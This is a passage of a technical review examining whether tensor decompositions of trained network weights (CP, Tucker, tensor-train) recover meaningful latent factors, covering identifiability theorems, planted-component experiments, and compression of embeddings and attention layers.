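up to a constant. The vector $a_j$ holds the input weights of hidden unit $j$, and $\sigma$ is a sigmoid-like nonlinear function. The raw moments of inputs and outputs don't have the $a_j$ as components, because $\sigma$ distorts them. The paper therefore multiplies each output $y$ by a tensor $S_3(x)$ computed from the third derivatives of the input's probability density. Averaged over the data, this product equals the average third derivative of $f$. By the chain rule, each derivative of a hidden unit's output brings out another factor of $a_j$, so

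$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, S_3(x)\,] = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j\, a_j \otimes a_j \otimes a_j, \qquad \lambda_j = c_j\, \mathbb{E}[\sigma'''(a_j \cdot x + b_j)]$$

The components are the weight vectors of the hidden units, which can have positive or negative entries. Decomposing the tensor recovers these vectors, and simpler methods then estimate the $b_j$ and $c_j$.

The inputs must be continuous, and their density must be known or estimated. Janzamin and colleagues point out that with binary inputs the task would include learning parity from noisy examples, which is believed to be hard. Every $\lambda_j$ must be nonzero, since a unit with $\lambda_j = 0$ would not appear in the tensor. The weight vectors must be linearly independent, which limits the number of hidden units to the number of inputs $d$, though using higher moments raises this limit to the order of $d^2$. For Gaussian inputs, the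 number of examples required by the guarantee grows with $d^3$, and for the 4,096 inputs of a layer in LLaMA-3-8B this factor alone is about 69 billion. The paper leaves guarantees for deeper networks as an open problem.

The tensor in this result comes from inputs and outputs, and its factors are the network's weights. Someone who decomposes a trained weight tensor is looking for factors of those factors. The recovered $a_j$ describe how the network computes its output from $x$, but the theorem doesn't show that they are hidden causes of $x$.

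Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025), in *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, treat the same question for networks of any depth: when does the function that a network computes determine its weights? Each hidden unit in their networks raises a weighted sum of its inputs to a fixed power $r$. One can always reorder the units of a layer, or multiply a unit's input weights by a constant and divide its output weights by the $r$th power of that constant. For a network with $d_0$ inputs, $d_1$ hidden units and $d_2$ outputs, no other freedom remains for almost all weights if

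$$r \;\geq\; \frac{2d_1 - \min(d_1, d_2)}{\min(d_0, d_1) - 1}$$

The proof applies a Kruskal-type condition to the CP decomposition that such a network defines. With 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and units that square their sums, the condition holds for up to 6,143 hidden units. A layer with four times as many hidden units as inputs would need an exponent $r$ of at least 8 to meet it. Usevich and colleagues note that sharper uniqueness theorems could improve the condition, so a wider layer may still be identifiable.

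Their main theorem extends this to deep networks. If every pair of successive layers is identifiable as a separate network, then the whole network is identifiable in a slightly weaker sense, which allows a finite number of different weight settings. For this test, each pair's number of inputs is the width of the narrowest layer up to that point. Networks whose layers never get wider from input to output meet the requirements under mild conditions, which proves a conjecture from earlier work.

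For such networks, the function determines the hidden units, so two researchers who studied only its inputs and outputs could in principle find the same units. This guarantee, like other generic ones, excludes a set of weights with zero volume, including weights for which two vectors in a layer are parallel. An identifiable unit also needn't be meaningful, since the only correct description of it may be that it responds to a mixture of two unrelated topics.

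### Which premises a trained weight tensor lacks

In the theorems on recovering individual latent variables, a latent model generates the tensor, its decomposition is unique, and the estimated tensor is close to the exact one. Non-negativity can help make the decomposition unique but isn't required.

A CP decomposition of a trained weight tensor may satisfy the uniqueness condition, but it is less clear that it would be accurate enough. Weights have no sampling error, but a decomposition with a few hundred components leaves a residual, which acts as error in the same way. The bound of Anandkumar and colleagues would require that residual to be very small, and it may not be, because an exact fit probably needs far more components.

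These theorems assume a latent model, which an arbitrary weight tensor doesn't have. Nobody has shown that training stores the hidden causes of the data as components of the weights, and in a simple case one can prove that it doesn't. In the ICA example, one data set contains the points (±2, 0) and (0, ±2), and the other contains the points (±1.41, ±1.41). If a linear network is trained to reproduce each point at its output, the average squared error depends on the data only through the means and covariances, which are the same in both sets. Gradient descent on the full data therefore produces identical weights from the same starting point. No decomposition of those weights, with or without negative factors, can recover the different mixing directions of the two data sets, although ICA can recover them from the data.

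Nonlinear networks can respond to higher moments, so their weights may hold more information about the sources. The architecture and training determine whether that information is in CP components, in some other format or spread over several layers, and none of the theorems above covers how the weights store it. The theorems would apply more directly to moment tensors of a network's activations if the activations followed one of these models, which a researcher could test.

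## Experiments in which the right factors are known

The theorems don't establish what training stores in a network's weights, but experimenters can test recovery directly by choosing the components themselves. They multiply out a few components to make a target, fit a decomposition or a small network to it, and compare the result with what they put in. *A Practical Randomized CP Tensor Decomposition* (2017) uses a standard measure of success called the score. It pairs each fitted component with a true one, averages how closely the pairs agree, and keeps the pairing with the highest average. The fit measures only how close the multiplied-out tensor is to the target. Many experiments report only the fit, although on noisy data the decomposition with the best fit doesn't necessarily have the best score.

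### Counting components

Arefin and colleagues tested their predictions about tied and untied units on quadratic functions of eight inputs. Each target added the squares of some inputs and subtracted the squares of others, as in $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - x_3^2 - x_4^2$. The theory predicts that this example needs four tied units, which each square one projection, or two untied ones. In all six combinations of positive and negative squares that they tried, the error stayed large with one unit fewer than predicted and fell to the computer's rounding error at the predicted number. In a related test on the four-square example, one, two and three tied units left relative squared errors of 75, 50 and 25 per cent, as the theory predicts.

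The error reveals the number of units here, but it doesn't reveal which units they are. Since

$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2)^2,$$

a network that squares the sum and the difference fits as well as one that squares the two inputs.

Even the number of components is hard to find when they resemble one another. *Newton's Method for CP Decomposition* (2026) built 200 × 200 × 200 tensors from 12 strongly overlapping components and fitted 10, 12 and 14 components to them. With 10, the relative error was only about 0.02, although two components were missing. With 14, the error could reach zero, but the solution was no longer unique, and a true component could be split between two fitted ones, which a researcher could mistake for two separate factors.

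Using the correct number of components is not always enough to recover the right factors. *Understanding the Rank of Tensor Networks via an Intuitive Example-Driven Approach* (2025) decomposed a signal with three known frequencies into three CP components. All three components contained the 20 Hz frequency, two contained the 40 Hz frequency, and every run of the algorithm gave a different set of components.

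### A tiny error with the wrong components

Arefin and colleagues ran a harder test with the functions $x_1^{k-1}x_2$ for $k$ from 2 to 5, which need one untied unit or $k$ tied ones. They fitted the polynomial's coefficients directly, which avoids sampling noise. One untied unit matched the target to within rounding error at every degree, and one tied unit clearly failed.

With at least two tied units but fewer than $k$, no exact solution exists, but the losses still fell to between about $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-9}$, with one outlier, because two large and nearly identical components can almost cancel. Running the optimiser for five times as long changed the stalled losses by no more than 10 per cent. At degree five, the loss stayed between about $10^{-7}$ and $5 \times 10^{-10}$ even with five, six or seven tied units, which are enough for an exact match. We therefore can't infer from a loss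 of that size whether an exact solution exists. Arefin and colleagues count a target as fitted once the loss is below $10^{-8}$, and the best fits with too few units meet that criterion.

They then examined $x_1^2x_2$ more closely, using more starting points and recording the components as well as the error. The condition number in the table measures how much the components change when the tensor changes slightly.

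| Units | Relative squared error | Size of largest component | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 untied | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁹ | 1.00 | 1.7 |
| 1 tied | 0.56 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| 2 tied | 5.4 × 10⁻¹² | 83 | 44 million |
| 3 tied | 1.5 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.47 | uninformative |

With two tied units, the error is negligible, but the largest component is more than a hundred times the tensor's size of 0.58. Checking the size and sensitivity of the components can reveal this problem, even when the true components are unknown.

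The fit with three tied units is exact and its components are small, but they aren't unique. For any nonzero number $t$,

$$x_1^2x_2 = \frac{1}{6t}\left[(x_1 + t x_2)^3 - (x_1 - t x_2)^3 - 2t^3 x_2^3\right]$$

so $t = 1$ and $t = 2$ give different sets of three components for the same function. (This is why the condition number is uninformative.) The single untied unit is unique apart from scale.

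The quadratic test used three random seeds with eight restarts each, and the monomial test used two seeds with five restarts each. Every target was a synthetic polynomial. These experiments are too small to estimate how often misleading fits occur, but a single misleading fit is enough to show that a tiny error does not guarantee the right components.

### Exact solutions that fitting misses

Fitting can also fail when the right components exist, so a failed fit is poor evidence that they are absent. Arefin and colleagues built polynomials in three variables from three known units, then tried to fit three units from 60 random starts. They counted a run as a recovery if its relative squared error fell below $10^{-10}$. At degree three, 80 per cent of the untied runs and 33 per cent of the tied runs met this threshold. At degrees five and six, none of the untied runs did, although the known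 units fit the target essentially perfectly. Adding a spare unit at degree five produced one recovery in 60 runs, and adding two produced none.

"Recovery" here means a low error, because the fitted units weren't matched to the original ones. For untied units at degree three, a match would have been unlikely. Ignoring rescalings that cancel, an untied unit in three variables has five free parameters, so three units have 15, but a cubic polynomial in three variables has only ten coefficients. Infinitely many sets of three units therefore fit the target exactly, and a successful run finds one of them. If three tied units have linearly independent vectors, however, Kruskal's condition guarantees that an exact fit consists of the original units.

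*StrassenNets* (2017) ran into the same difficulty with Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices using seven multiplications of numbers instead of the usual eight. This amounts to writing the matrix multiplication tensor with seven components instead of eight. The paper trained a small network with seven products on 100,000 pairs of random matrices, then restricted its weights to −1, 0 and 1. It took around 25 random starts to find an exact scheme, and most starts ended with a positive error.

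Arefin and colleagues also tried to copy a trained layer with eight inputs, eight outputs and eight untied hidden units, which used the same nonlinear function as deployed models. They made six attempts to train another layer of the same design to reproduce it. The relative errors ranged from 0.003 to 0.15, although copying the weights would have given zero. Layers with 12 tied units, which have the same number of parameters, were more accurate, with a median error of 0.0009, even though the original layer's units were untied.

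### Interactions planted in bilinear networks

An experimenter can also train a network on a task with several independent parts and check whether each part is learned in separate weights. Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, compared bilinear networks with ordinary multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which apply a function such as ReLU to each hidden unit separately. In their theory, the singular directions of a bilinear network's interaction matrix grow independently under idealised training from small weights.

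To test this, they gave networks pairs of 32-dimensional vectors $e$ and $e'$ and asked for

$$60\,(u_1 \cdot e)(v_1 \cdot e') + 60\,(u_2 \cdot e)(v_2 \cdot e')$$

In the clearest case, $u_1$ was perpendicular to $u_2$ and $v_1$ to $v_2$. The networks were trained on the sum of the two terms, then retrained on the second term alone. How much of each term remained was measured by $u_1^{\top} M v_1$ and $u_2^{\top} M v_2$, where $M$ is the matrix that the bilinear network applies to its two inputs. Bilinear networks lost the first term and kept the second at about 60, and two gated designs behaved similarly. ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks reached only about 30 on the second term.

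Because $u_1^{\top} M v_1$ is the bilinear network's output for the inputs $u_1$ and $v_1$, this result doesn't by itself show that the network recovered the planted components. The matrix has 1,024 entries, and the 8,000 training examples would normally be enough to determine all of them. A bilinear network that fits the data perfectly must then pass the test, whatever its individual hidden units compute. In the perpendicular case, the matrix doesn't even uniquely determine the two terms. They have equal strength, so rotating $u_1$ and $u_2$ by 45 degrees, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ likewise, leaves $M$ unchanged. Nema and colleagues could measure the terms separately because they already knew the directions.

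The ordinary networks' output was measured at the same special inputs. A random unit vector in 32 dimensions overlaps only slightly with $u_1$, so each term is typically about 2 in training, compared with 60 in the test. The low outputs may show that these networks extrapolate badly rather than that they mix up the two terms.

Another of their experiments does look at individual units. It splits the input into three groups of 16 numbers, and the target is the sum of one interaction between groups 1 and 2 and another between groups 2 and 3. After training, each hidden unit in the bilinear network took part in at most one interaction, while most of the ReLU network's units took input from all three groups. Nema and colleagues then deleted units in order of their contribution to the first interaction. They could remove nearly all of the first interaction from the bilinear network while keeping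 over 90 per cent of the second, but in the ReLU network both declined together.

The bilinear form alone doesn't force this separation. Let $a$ be the projection of group 1 that matters for the task, $b$ and $c$ the two projections of group 2, and $d$ the projection of group 3. Then

$$ab + cd = \tfrac{1}{2}(b + c)(a + d) + \tfrac{1}{2}(b - c)(a - d)$$

and both units on the right read all three groups. A bilinear network could use either pair. However, Nema and colleagues trained with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which favours weights that are exactly zero and hence the pair on the left. The ReLU network had the same penalty and still mixed the interactions, so the architecture matters. But they report no run without the penalty, so we can't tell how much of the separation it caused. The penalty also had an easy job because the planted groups lined up with the input coordinates,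 whereas concepts in a language model may not.

It is debatable which solution counts as correct in Nema and colleagues' test on addition modulo 97. They treat each possible answer as a table over all pairs of inputs, and use entropy to measure how evenly the table's strength is spread over frequencies. Their chosen ideal uses 97 frequencies equally, which gives an entropy of 4.6. Bilinear networks reached about 3.5, equivalent to 33 equally strong frequencies, while ReLU and sigmoid networks stayed below 2, equivalent to fewer than eight. Nema and colleagues interpret the low values as memorisation. However, a single nonzero frequency $w$ is enough to add correctly, because $\cos(2\pi w(a + b - c)/97)$ is largest when the candidate answer $c$ equals $a + b$ modulo 97. A network with few frequencies might therefore have learned a valid method that differs from their ideal.

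Their remaining tasks measure behaviour over many steps. On a cycle of 400 nodes, for example, the bilinear network could apply "move to the next node" about 80 times before losing accuracy, while the ordinary networks could do so fewer than ten times. This result supports the claim that bilinear networks learn such rules more accurately, but it doesn't test the networks' components. Nema and colleagues acknowledge that they chose tasks with clear algebraic structure and that the results may not carry over to open-ended ones.

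### The same function with different factors

If two networks have different weights, one would like to know whether they also compute different things. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, propose a measure called tensor similarity for networks whose outputs are polynomials of their inputs, such as bilinear ones. It first averages each weight tensor over all orders of its input modes and then computes a kind of cosine between the two tensors. For two bilinear layers with one output and symmetric matrices $A$ and $B$, the formula is

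$$\mathrm{sim}(A,B) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(AB) + \mathrm{tr}(A)\,\mathrm{tr}(B)}{\|A\|\,\|B\|}, \qquad \|A\|^2 = 2\,\mathrm{tr}(A^2) + \mathrm{tr}(A)^2$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. The numerator is the average product of the two outputs when the inputs are independent standard normal variables, so no data are needed. The similarity is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other.

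The two matrices that both compute $x_1x_2$, one with a single entry of 1 and the other with entries 5 and −4, have a tensor similarity of 1, although the ordinary cosine between their entries is 0.78. The two ways of writing $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$ with different hidden units also have a similarity of 1, so this value doesn't show that two networks have the same factors. A low but nonzero similarity doesn't show that two functions share an input, either. The similarity of $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ is 1/3 because neither is ever negative.

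Averaging over all orders of the inputs takes too much computation in deeper networks, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise each layer separately. For example, one network might compute $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ in its first layer and multiply them in its second, while another does the same with $x_1x_3$ and $x_2x_4$. Both compute $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, but the layer-by-layer formula for bilinear networks gives them a similarity of 0. A similarity of 1 still guarantees that the functions are proportional, but a lower value may only mean that the networks reach the same result by different intermediate steps.

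In their experiments, they deliberately changed how networks behaved. In one, they trained a network to recognise house numbers and then taught it to call any image with a small black diamond a 9. It did so on 96 per cent of such images, while its accuracy on clean test images was 81 per cent. To test whether a similarity measure could detect the change, they compared versions of the network saved before and after it. They took the average similarity between versions from the same side of the change and subtracted the average between versions from opposite sides. The difference was 0.09 for outputs on clean images, 0.15 for raw weights and 0.24 for tensor similarity, or 0.43 when tensor similarity was restricted to the output for the digit 9. Outputs on images with the diamond gave 0.62, but using them requires knowing the trigger in advance.

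In a network learning modular addition, tensor similarity showed that the function was still changing after the network had reached perfect accuracy on unseen examples. It also distinguished training phases of a two-layer language model with about 2.9 million parameters. Assuming normally distributed inputs did little harm in a toy task, where tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of actual outputs for eight of nine input distributions. The correlation fell to 0.61 when one input was always −10, because some of the weights then hardly affected the result. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say they demonstrated the detection of changes more thoroughly than their attribution to particular components.

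The true components of a language model are unknown, so researchers can't score a decomposition of its weights against them. Experiments on targets with known components can show whether a method recovers components of a given kind, and which warning signs appear when it fails. They can't show that a language model's weights contain such components, because an algorithm that perfectly recovers 12 planted components will also return 12 components from a tensor of random numbers.

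## Compression studies of embedding and attention weights

Papers that factorise language-model weights to shrink them report the number of parameters in the factors and how well the smaller model performs. This literature would be a large body of evidence for latent variables in weights if the factors that compress best were also the meaningful ones, and that depends on what the fitting procedure minimises.

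### What compression minimises

To compress a trained model, one usually starts by minimising the reconstruction error

$$\|W - Z\|^2 = \sum_{i,j,k} (W_{ijk} - Z_{ijk})^2$$

where $W$ is the trained tensor and $Z$ can be any tensor that the chosen format can represent at the chosen ranks. An error of 0.1 costs the same in every entry, whatever effect that entry has on the network's output.

Suppose a layer computes $y_1 = x_1$ and $y_2 = 2x_2$, where $x_1$ is typically about 10 in size and $x_2$ about 0.1, and the compressed layer can keep only one component. Dropping the weight of 1 adds 1 to the squared reconstruction error of the weights, and dropping the weight of 2 adds 4, so the algorithm keeps the second component. The layer's outputs then have a squared error of about 100, whereas keeping the first component would have given an error of about 0.04.

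Tarasov and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental evidence from Zagitov and colleagues that this mismatch occurs in practice, and that light retraining recovers only part of the lost quality. Some methods therefore measure the error in a layer's outputs on sample text instead. LatentLLM does this for groups of matrices such as queries and keys. Its objective would keep the first component in the example above. A researcher who named the surviving component after a concept would thus name a different component under each objective, although the network is the same.

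One can also train the factors directly on a task, such as predicting the next token. This fully accounts for what matters to the output, but the task loss depends on the factors only through the tensor they multiply out to. If gauge freedom allows many sets of factors for that tensor, they all have the same loss, as they do under the other two objectives. Penalizing the squared size of the factor entries rules out some of these sets but doesn't leave a single one, because rotating a bond index leaves the sum of squares unchanged. CP factors can be unique for a given tensor, but even then the objective determines them only through that tensor.

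An objective that rewarded zeros in the core would favor some bases over others, because rotating a sparse core usually fills in the zeros. LeSTD, a 2026 method for attention weights, comes close to this by removing unimportant entries from the core of a Tucker decomposition. But according to Tarasov and colleagues, it first computes the factors in the ordinary way, so the pruning starts from whichever basis the Tucker algorithm returned.

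### A tensor train for the vocabulary

In *Tensorized Embedding Layers*, Hrinchuk, Khrulkov and colleagues (2019) replaced the embedding table with a tensor train and trained it together with the rest of the model. They wanted to avoid a limit of ordinary low-rank factorisation. Writing a table with $I$ tokens and $J$ coordinates as the product of an $I \times R$ matrix and an $R \times J$ matrix shrinks it by a factor of at most $J/R$, and $R$ can't be much below $J$ without hurting the model.

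In their format, each core handles one digit of the token's number and one digit of the coordinate's number. Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which factorises as 40 × 50 × 25, and embeddings with 512 = 8 × 8 × 8 coordinates. Counting from zero, token 12,345 gets its three digits by division:

$$12{,}345 = 9 \times 1{,}250 + 43 \times 25 + 20$$

so its digits are (9, 43, 20). To look up the token's embedding, the layer takes slice 9 of the first core, slice 43 of the second and slice 20 of the third, and multiplies them to get the 512 coordinates. With a bond dimension of 16, the three cores hold 5,120, 102,400 and 3,200 numbers. That is 110,720 in total instead of 25.6 million, a saving by a factor of 231.

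The cores have only 115 slices between them, so the 50,000 tokens have to share. Which tokens share a slice depends on their numbers:

| Tokens | Slices in common with token 12,345 |
|---|---|
| 12,325 to 12,349 | the first and second |
| the rest of 11,250 to 12,499 | the first |
| every 25th token (…, 12,320, 12,370, …) | the third |

Tokens 12,499 and 12,500 are neighbours in the vocabulary, but their digits are (9, 49, 24) and (10, 0, 0), so they share no slice. The order of the digits is also a convention. A footnote in the paper describes the reshaping as column-major, meaning the first digit changes fastest. Token 12,345 would then become (25, 8, 6) and share two slices with tokens 12,320 to 12,359.

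Hrinchuk and colleagues kept the order of a standard tokenizer, which sorts tokens by frequency. The first digit (in the table's order) therefore carries some information, since slice 0 of the first core is used for the 1,250 most common tokens and slice 39 for the 1,250 rarest. The third digit carries almost none, and words with related meanings share slices only by chance.

The bond index is also hard to read as a property of a token. The slice of the first core for digit 9 is an 8 × 16 table, with a separate row of bond values for each first digit of the coordinate's number. Token 12,345 therefore has eight values for bond index 3, and all 1,250 tokens with first digit 9 have the same eight. A bond dimension of 16 also doesn't mean that 16 features describe the vocabulary. Hrinchuk and colleagues chose the format partly because the assembled table can still have full matrix rank, so its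 embeddings can spread over all 512 directions.

The layer compressed embedding tables well. In the reported results, the table for classifying the sentiment of film reviews was 441 times smaller, and accuracy rose by one percentage point. The table was 15 times smaller for English–German translation, with a drop of 0.3 points in BLEU, a score for translation quality, and 3.8 times smaller for language modelling on Wikipedia text. These ratios differ so much partly because the tasks differ. Classifying a review may require little more information about most words than how favourable they are, and a few numbers per token can hold that in almost any arrangement.

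One later method, TensorGPT, by Xu, Xu and Mandic, avoids sharing between unrelated tokens by fitting a separate tensor train to every row of a trained embedding table. Tarasov and colleagues calculate that for LLaMA-3-8B, with each row folded into an 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 block, the table becomes 128 times smaller with bond dimension 1 and 12.8 times smaller with bond dimension 4. The numbering of the tokens no longer matters. But since no two tokens share a core, nothing connects bond index 2 in the train for "cat" with bond index 2 in the train for "dog". A latent variable of the vocabulary would need values for both words on a common scale, which these factors do not provide.

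MorphTE (2022) stores vectors for morphemes, such as "un-" and "kind", and builds each word's vector from products of its morphemes' vectors. Words that share a morpheme therefore share factors by design. These factors have names that make linguistic sense, but the names come from an external program that splits words into morphemes, not from the decomposition.

### Renumbering the tokens

If the factors depended on the digits of a token's number, renumbering the vocabulary should change the factors. A toy vocabulary of four tokens shows how much. Each embedding is a single number, 1 for two of the tokens and 5 for the other two. The tokens are numbered from 0 to 3, and writing each number as two binary digits lets the table fold into a 2 × 2 matrix.

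| Values of tokens 0, 1, 2, 3 | Bond dimension needed | Core that separates the 1s from the 5s |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 5, 5 | 1 | the first |
| 1, 5, 1, 5 | 1 | the second |
| 1, 5, 5, 1 | 2 | neither alone |

The embeddings are the same in every row, but the required bond size and the core that holds the distinction depend on how the tokens are numbered. In the first two rows, one digit happens to separate the two kinds of token, and a researcher could reasonably name it. If a vocabulary were numbered so that its digits stood for grammatical number or part of speech, its cores might be readable in the same way.

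Hrinchuk and colleagues call finding the best order an appealing problem and leave it for future work. They did try a tensor ring, which joins the two ends of the chain, in the hope that it would be less sensitive to token order, but saw no benefit. (A ring treats all cyclic shifts of the digits alike. It doesn't change which tokens share a digit.)

Others have reordered entries for a different purpose. *EinSort* (2026) applies a reversible permutation to a tensor, decomposes the result, and undoes the permutation. Tarasov and colleagues describe applying it to the cache of keys and values that a model keeps while generating text, not to the vocabulary. They note that sorting a matrix's entries makes low-rank approximation much more accurate, but that storing the permutation can take a lot of space. TQCompressor also permutes rows and columns before decomposing GPT-2's weights.

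Sorting the entries of a high-rank matrix can give it low rank. For example, if a 100 × 100 matrix contains the whole numbers from 1 to 10,000 in any order, sorting them row by row puts $100(i-1) + j$ in row $i$ and column $j$, so the sorted matrix has rank 2. The permutation now contains everything specific to the original matrix, and the two components describe only the sorting. A permutation chosen to reduce rank therefore doesn't give the digits a meaning.

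A better test would be to number the tokens by meaning, retrain the embedding layer, and compare it with one whose tokens are numbered at random. Tarasov and colleagues list a vocabulary organized by how related its tokens are as one possible benefit of tensor methods, but they record no published work on it.

### Attention heads with shared factors

Attention weights don't need digits, because layers, heads and matrix types are natural modes. Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *TensorLLM*, use them to compress one attention layer at a time. They stack each head's four matrices into a tensor with modes for model dimension, head dimension and matrix type. Head $h$ then gets the decomposition

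$$W^{(h)}_{ijk} \approx \sum_{p,q,s} G^{(h)}_{pqs}\, a_{ip}\, b_{jq}\, c_{ks}$$

All heads share the factor matrices $a$, $b$ and $c$, and each head has its own core $G^{(h)}$. This is a Tucker decomposition of the four-mode stack that leaves the head mode uncompressed. The method minimises the squared error over the stack and uses no data or retraining.

They tested it on four question sets with three models: RoBERTa (125 million parameters), GPT-J (6 billion) and LLaMA 2 (7 billion). Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations, which they attribute to removing noise from the weights. The table gives their results for GPT-J. The third column shows the best result from a further experiment that compressed only one of the four matrix types at a time.

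| Question set | Original accuracy (%) | Best single matrix type (%) | All four together (%) | Loss before and after | Compression of the layer's attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 19.6 | 19.7 | 20.15 | 3.40 → 4.49 | 247× |
| FEVER | 50.2 | 56.1 | 58.9 | 1.24 → 1.02 | 15× |
| Bios Profession | 75.6 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 4.64 → 4.57 | 75× |
| WikidataQA | 51.8 | 51.0 | 68.8 | 3.52 → 2.63 | 47× |

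The results are less favorable when measured by loss than by accuracy. The loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct answer, rose in four of the 12 combinations. For LLaMA 2 on HotPotQA, it went from 3.15 to 9.80 while accuracy improved by two points. In FEVER, the model judges whether a claim is true or false, so GPT-J's accuracy was close to chance before compression. Part of its gain could come from correcting a bias towards one of the answers.

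The most extreme compression is the hardest to interpret. An attention layer of GPT-J has about 67 million weights, roughly 1 per cent of the model, and compression by a factor of 247 leaves about 270,000. The shared factors may have kept exactly what the model needs from that layer. Alternatively, the model may hardly need the layer's attention to answer these questions, in which case almost any factors would work. Removing the layer's attention completely would distinguish the two explanations, but Gu and colleagues do not report trying this.

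They also acknowledge that different question sets need different settings for the best results. For GPT-J, the best compression ranges from 15-fold to 247-fold across question sets. If the columns of the factor matrices were latent variables of the model, one would expect their number to depend on the weights, not on the questions used for testing.

Gu and colleagues justify sharing factors across heads by pointing to earlier studies of attention patterns. These found that heads in the same layer tend to resemble one another, and that individual heads specialise, for instance in word position or named entities. Gu and colleagues conjecture that the shared factors correspond to patterns at a similar level of abstraction, and the separate cores to each head's specialisation.

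None of their experiments tests this idea. The comparison with single matrix types varies whether queries, keys, values and outputs are compressed together, but the heads share factors in every version. A closer comparison applies LASER, an existing method that removes the smallest singular values from individual matrices, to the feed-forward layers, and compresses the attention weights with either shared Tucker factors or LASER. Accuracy was higher with the Tucker factors in all 12 combinations. But a singular value decomposition of the full query matrix already makes all heads share one set of input directions. The heads therefore share factors under both treatments, so the comparison isn't evidence that sharing helps.

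One could test the conjecture by grouping heads from the same layer and, separately, heads from different layers, giving both groups the same number of parameters, and comparing the fits. A better fit within layers would not be evidence about abstraction without an independent measure of abstraction. Two heads can also share a subspace without having anything else in common. For example, if head 1 reads only the direction (1, 0) and head 2 reads only (0, 1), two shared columns fit both heads exactly.

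Another problem is that the shared factor for the head dimension assumes that a given coordinate, such as the fifth, means something similar in every head. But one can change each head's value and output coordinates separately without affecting the model. Gu and colleagues say their approach is more interpretable because of its link to how heads work, but they don't examine any columns of the factor matrices or entries of the cores.

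### Attention built from factors

Other designs build factors into the attention mechanism and train the model from scratch. As Tarasov and colleagues describe them, these designs often factorise something other than a weight tensor.

| Design | What it factorises | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Block-term attention (Ma and colleagues, 2019) | the queries, keys and values computed for a text | block-term |
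| Tensor Product Attention (2025) | each token's queries, keys and values | sum of outer products |
| Tucker Attention (2026) | the attention weights | Tucker |

In block-term attention, the query, key and value matrices computed for a text are the factor matrices. All blocks share them and differ only in their diagonal cores, and each block takes the place of a head. It would be natural to read the blocks as separate variables, but the algebra doesn't allow it. If $q_r$, $k_r$ and $v_r$ are the $r$th columns of the three matrices and $g^{(n)}_r$ is the $r$th diagonal entry of core $n$, then

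$$\sum_{n=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R} g^{(n)}_r\; q_r \circ k_r \circ v_r \;=\; \sum_{r=1}^{R}\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{K} g^{(n)}_r\Big)\, q_r \circ k_r \circ v_r$$

Only the sum of the cores matters, so a single block with the summed core could replace all $K$ blocks, and that core could be split among any number of blocks. Ma and colleagues' models had three to five times fewer parameters than the baselines. Their perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 3 per cent higher on one data set and 11 per cent lower on another. Tarasov and colleagues caution that the baselines also differed in depth and width.

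Tensor Product Attention represents each token's keys, a matrix with one row per head, as a sum of a few outer products, each between a vector over heads and a vector over the head dimension. In a layer the size of LLaMA-3-8B's with 32 key heads, using two terms each for keys and values reduces the cache from 8,192 numbers per token to 640. The survey classifies this as CP, but with only two modes it is an ordinary matrix factorisation, so the two terms aren't unique. Both vectors also depend on the token's hidden state, so interpreting them would describe the network's activations on a text, not its stored weights.

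Tucker Attention rewrites the attention computation in tensor form and factorises the weight tensors using a Tucker structure, to exploit redundancy between heads. As in any Tucker decomposition, the factors are not unique, because an invertible change of basis in a factor can be cancelled by a matching change in the core tensor.

The survey compares the compression methods by compression ratio, perplexity and benchmark scores. For Tensor Product Attention and Tucker Attention, it lists only the format and whether the method requires training from scratch. It counts only three substantive works that use tensors for interpretability, none of which is a compression study.

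### Low rank in the chosen arrangement

If trained weights fit closely into a small tensor train or Tucker decomposition without retraining, their entries are related in that arrangement, because independent random numbers in a large tensor wouldn't fit closely. Whole-model tests suggest that this structure is limited. For GPT-J, LeSTD raises perplexity by less than 1 per cent at a compression ratio of 1.25, but multiplies it by more than five at a ratio of 2.5. For OPT-6.7B, LatentLLM raises perplexity by 0.8 per cent at a ratio of 1.11 and by 54 per cent at 1.67.

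When a model is trained in factorised form from the start, as Hrinchuk and colleagues' embeddings were, good performance shows that a low-rank tensor is enough for the task, but not that an ordinary network would have learned one. Retraining after compression makes it harder to attribute the result to structure in the original weights, because the final factors no longer approximate them.

The result depends partly on how the weights are arranged in the tensor, even when no index is split into digits. Elichi and Jbilou (2026), in *Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models*, stack weight matrices into a tensor and apply a discrete cosine transform along the third mode before truncating. This transform concentrates the signal in a few terms when neighbouring slices are similar. If the slices were attention heads, whose order is arbitrary, renumbering the heads would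 change the transformed slices and therefore which components are kept.

A low Tucker rank doesn't depend on such an ordering. If all the heads in a layer read from the same 1,024-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional model, that remains true however the heads are numbered and whatever basis is chosen, and it could well reflect something the heads have in common. But the subspace contains infinitely many directions, and neither the reconstruction error nor the task loss singles out one to interpret as a latent variable.

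## Inspection of factors in trained networks

To interpret a factor, one has to choose a basis by some rule other than reconstruction error or task loss, then look at what the factor responds to. Researchers have done this with bond indices, bilinear layers and the singular vectors of ordinary weight matrices. All of these factors can have both positive and negative entries.

### Bond features in a digit classifier

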